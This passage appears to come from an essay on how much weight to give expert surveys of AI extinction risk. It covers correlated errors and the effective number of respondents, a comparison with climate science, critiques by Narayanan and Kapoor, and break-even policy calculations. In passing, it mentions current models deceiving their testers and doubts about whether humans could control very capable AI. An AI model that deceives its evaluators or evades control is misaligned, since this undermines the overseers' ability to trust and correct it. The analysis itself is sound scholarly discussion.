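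Surveys have trouble meeting the condition that experts share terms. Miller discusses Steve Fuller's argument that agreement in a poll is "accidental", because each person may have understood the question differently and a new wording could change the result. This worry clearly applies to ESPAI's respondents, whose dates for the automation of all tasks were decades apart from their dates for the automation of all occupations.

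Meeting this condition can make experts less independent, because those who work together learn to use words in the same way but also pick up each other's mistakes. Miller rejects Goldman's demand for separate routes to a belief, partly because groups that argue and divide up the work often do better than isolated individuals. That seems right for questions on which someone can run an experiment and prove the group wrong, but it is less convincing for extinction from AI, where a group could repeat the same mistake for decades.

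### How many judges 2,778 respondents are worth

Statisticians can put a number on the loss from shared mistakes. Let *n* people estimate the same quantity, with errors of equal typical size, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. If one person's error has variance σ², the variance of the average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

The average of *m* independent people would have variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

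effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the 2,778 people who took the 2023 ESPAI, a ρ of 0.1 gives 2,778 / (1 + 277.7), or about ten.

| ρ | 10 people | 100 people | 2,778 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number of independent respondents can't exceed 1 / ρ, where ρ is the correlation between respondents' errors, however many people answer. At a ρ of 0.1, doubling the respondents from 2,778 to 5,556 would raise the effective number only from 9.97 to 9.98. Adding a second group of 2,778 whose errors were uncorrelated with the first group's would raise it to about 20, which is a good reason to survey different kinds of experts.

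Nobody knows the true ρ for forecasts of extinction, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. In other fields it is often well above 0.1. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a US survey in which about 40 professional forecasters predict economic growth and inflation every quarter. Averaging more than five forecasts improved accuracy only slightly. The average squared error levelled off at roughly 80% of a single forecaster's for growth and 60% for inflation. In the formula above, that fraction is ρ, so the panel would be equivalent to about 1.25 independent forecasters on growth and 1.7 on inflation.

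Language models used as judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk vary a lot from person to person, which probably makes their ρ lower than the economists'. A lower ρ doesn't necessarily mean a smaller shared error, because ρ also falls when individual answers get noisier and the shared error stays the same. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, also allows for a bias that every judge has, which averaging doesn't reduce. If AI researchers have such a bias, even ten is too high.

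The formula applies only when the answers are used as evidence about AI. When the aim is to find out what researchers think, each of the 2,778 answers counts in full, and the main concern is that researchers who didn't reply may hold different views.

### Climate attribution and AI catastrophe

AI risk and climate change differ on most of the conditions for trusting agreement among experts. People on both sides of the AI debate still cite the scientific consensus on climate change, usually to show what happens when the public ignores experts or when experts get carried away.

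| Condition | Humans have caused most of the recent warming | AI has a given chance of causing extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Scientists explain a change they have measured | Researchers forecast systems that nobody has built, and how people will respond |
| Independence | Partial, since many share data and models | Partial, since many have read the same arguments |
| Varied evidence | Temperature and gas measurements, physics, tested models | Theoretical arguments, analogies, experiments on current AI |
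| Interests | Strong on both sides, with public measurements as a check | Strong on both sides, with little to check forecasts against |

Climate scientists are not very independent of one another. *The insularity critique of climate science* quotes a report by the statistician Edward Wegman, who found that at least 43 researchers studying past temperatures had written papers with Michael Mann, a prominent colleague. Wegman concluded that "independent studies" in the field might be less independent than they looked.

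Varied evidence largely makes up for this. The colleagues Wegman counted reconstructed past climates, while Keeling measured carbon dioxide, and Manabe and Wetherald used physics to calculate its effect. Hansen's team had also tested a climate model against the cooling that followed a volcanic eruption. A mistake in one of these lines of work would not have produced the same mistake in the others.

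Different kinds of evidence about AI catastrophe depend on some of the same guesses. A researcher can argue that agents with many different goals would seek power, point to species that died out after humans arrived, or show that a current model deceives its testers. All three make the danger more plausible. But to get from any of them to a probability of catastrophe by 2100, the researcher has to guess how closely future systems will resemble the example and whether developers will fix the problem. If researchers made the same mistake in those guesses, it would affect all three arguments.

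Experts' interests can bias their judgments about AI risk in different directions. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies likewise have a reason to describe their products as safe. They also have a reason to describe them as immensely powerful, and warning about extinction can be a way to do so. Safety researchers depend on grants and jobs that exist because other people take the danger seriously, while researchers who study discrimination or misinformation compete with them for money and attention. Goldman adds that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to win funding, which is very hard for outsiders to detect.

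Grace has answered the charge that her survey was designed to please its funders. She writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for such work has been easy to find, so there was little reason to distort the results. She adds that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias, then add bias to please a funder. This is a fair defence of how her team ran the survey, but funders can also influence a field by choosing which questions to pay for, even when no one distorts the results.

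The camps have conflicting interests, so agreement between them would be strong evidence. The adversarial collaboration found some agreement on how capable AI will become, but no comparable agreement on the risk of catastrophe.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on such estimates. They say a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but nothing resembling extinction from AI has happened. The second is to use a reliable theory, but none exists for AI. The estimates therefore rest on the third, personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

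Experts have a firmer basis for estimating the risk from asteroids than the risk from AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives a rough size at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Both steps work because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had neither past cases nor a theory to draw on when they estimated the risk from AI, and the middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

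Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting very rare events, so a good track record might not justify trusting someone's judgement about them. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better forecaster reliably with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule.

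The figure of a trillion depends heavily on that set-up. If both forecasters predict the same events, their scores differ only on the rare ones. The same kind of calculation then gives about 80,000 events as enough, some 800 of them rare. A simpler check would also catch a large exaggeration. Someone who gives 1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events should see about ten of them happen, and would look badly wrong if none did. So skill with rare events can be measured in principle. But the stronger objection, the one about past cases, remains, because nobody has hundreds of cases that resemble extinction from AI.

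Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Besides the self-selection of AI researchers, they point out that people who work on safety can use a high p(doom) to signal commitment. Logarithmic scoring adds an incentive to avoid very low estimates, because anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers. That may be a sound political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

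They go on to say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader made a good objection, that the same uncertainty applies to this claim. Any claim about whether restrictions raise or lower the risk is also a forecast about unprecedented events, with no more past cases or theory to support it than the forecasts they reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' guesses. Grace concedes in the FAQ that there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable. Her reply to Dietterich, that the survey refutes the belief that nobody in AI is worried, would hold even if every forecast turned out to be wrong, because that belief is about researchers' opinions, which a survey measures directly.

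She also thinks the answers are a reason to investigate the danger seriously. This does treat opinion as evidence about AI, but it relies on that opinion much less than a policy based on the exact figure would. A patient whose doctor suspects a serious illness has good reason to get tested, even if the doctor can't say whether the chance is 2% or 20%.

### Scientists' forecasts and scientific forecasts

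Climate scientists have faced a similar attack. In *Global Warming*, Green and Armstrong (2007), two specialists in forecasting methods, checked an IPCC report against 140 forecasting principles. They concluded that the IPCC's procedures violated 72 of the 89 principles they had enough information to judge. They wrote that expert opinion has no value for long-range forecasts of complex situations unless the experts use tested forecasting methods. They added that agreement among experts is only weakly related to accuracy, especially when the experts work together, as the IPCC's do. They regarded climate models as opinions in mathematical form and concluded that a forecast of warming was no more credible than a forecast of cooling.

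Part of the criticism is reasonable. Green and Armstrong cite Philip Tetlock's study of 284 political and economic commentators, whose more than 82,000 forecasts were hardly better than those of non-experts. *The insularity critique of climate science* accepts their complaint that climate scientists had ignored research on forecasting, and adds that most academic fields ignore their neighbours. In the IPCC's defence, it says that the panel mostly presents scenarios of what would happen under given emissions, although these still contain forecasts. It also says that agreement among experts remains a positive sign even if they are poor forecasters.

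Green and Armstrong's weakest claim is that models are only opinions, which they support by arguing that models based on physics alone would all give the same answer. Models can share the same physics and still differ on uncertain details such as clouds, which changes how much warming they predict but not its direction. Hansen's model also reproduced the size and timing of the cooling after an eruption, which an opinion can't do. The world has kept warming since 2007, as NASA's record shows, so the forecast of warming did deserve more belief than the forecast of cooling.

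Green and Armstrong described the NDU's poll of climate experts as "a forecast by scientists, not a scientific forecast". That description fits the poll, and it also fits the surveys of AI researchers. The surveys rely only on respondents' judgement, with no equivalent of a climate model that someone can test against the past, and most respondents get no feedback on how good their judgement is.

### Decisions that don't need a combined number

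Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, questioned why anyone wants a single figure. He argued that when experts' opinions are hard to combine, analysts should take this as a warning to try another kind of analysis, and that a better formula is usually the wrong response. He thought studies of climate policy too often gathered the inputs "a benevolent world dictator" would need to weigh all costs against all benefits, although no such person exists and real decision-makers have narrower choices.

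One alternative is to work backwards from the decision. A policy is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster exceeds a break-even value:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss from the disaster)

Suppose a government counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion. It could pay for independent testing of AI systems or for a long halt in their development.

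| Invented policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | $100 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| Long halt in development | $1 trillion | 50% | 2% |

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both estimates justify the testing, so the government can go ahead with it without deciding which group to believe, but only the experts' estimate justifies the halt.

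Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do no harm if the risk turns out to be negligible. This is sensible advice for cheap measures, but it can't settle whether to adopt expensive ones. A government that refuses to consider a halt until the experts agree has in effect sided with the lower estimates. Break-even calculations also require a guess about how much of the risk a policy would remove.

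### What short-range success shows about 2100

Goldman thinks track records may be a newcomer's best guide to experts. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only a specialist can judge the prediction today, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it was right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't.

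People can trust an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130 because the calculation is the same as for next year's eclipse. Forecasting AI in 2100 is a different task from forecasting next year's benchmark scores, and success at one may be little evidence of skill at the other. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who has an excellent record on elections and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. The XPT results also support this, since participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved by 2025 was unrelated to their long-range estimates of risk.

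Short-range success isn't worthless. It shows that someone follows the evidence, avoids obvious errors and changes their mind when they should. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success in forecasting AI milestones is a reason to trust someone's later milestone forecasts. These matter for 2100 too, because a forecast of catastrophe can be broken into parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe, if AI is very capable)

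Splitting the forecast into whether very capable AI will be built and whether it would then cause an existential catastrophe leaves out disasters from weaker systems, but it shows which part of the forecast a track record supports. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration put the first part at about 90%. Their final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried experts, which implies about 0.13% and 22% for the second part. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and whether people could control it, and nobody has a track record on that.
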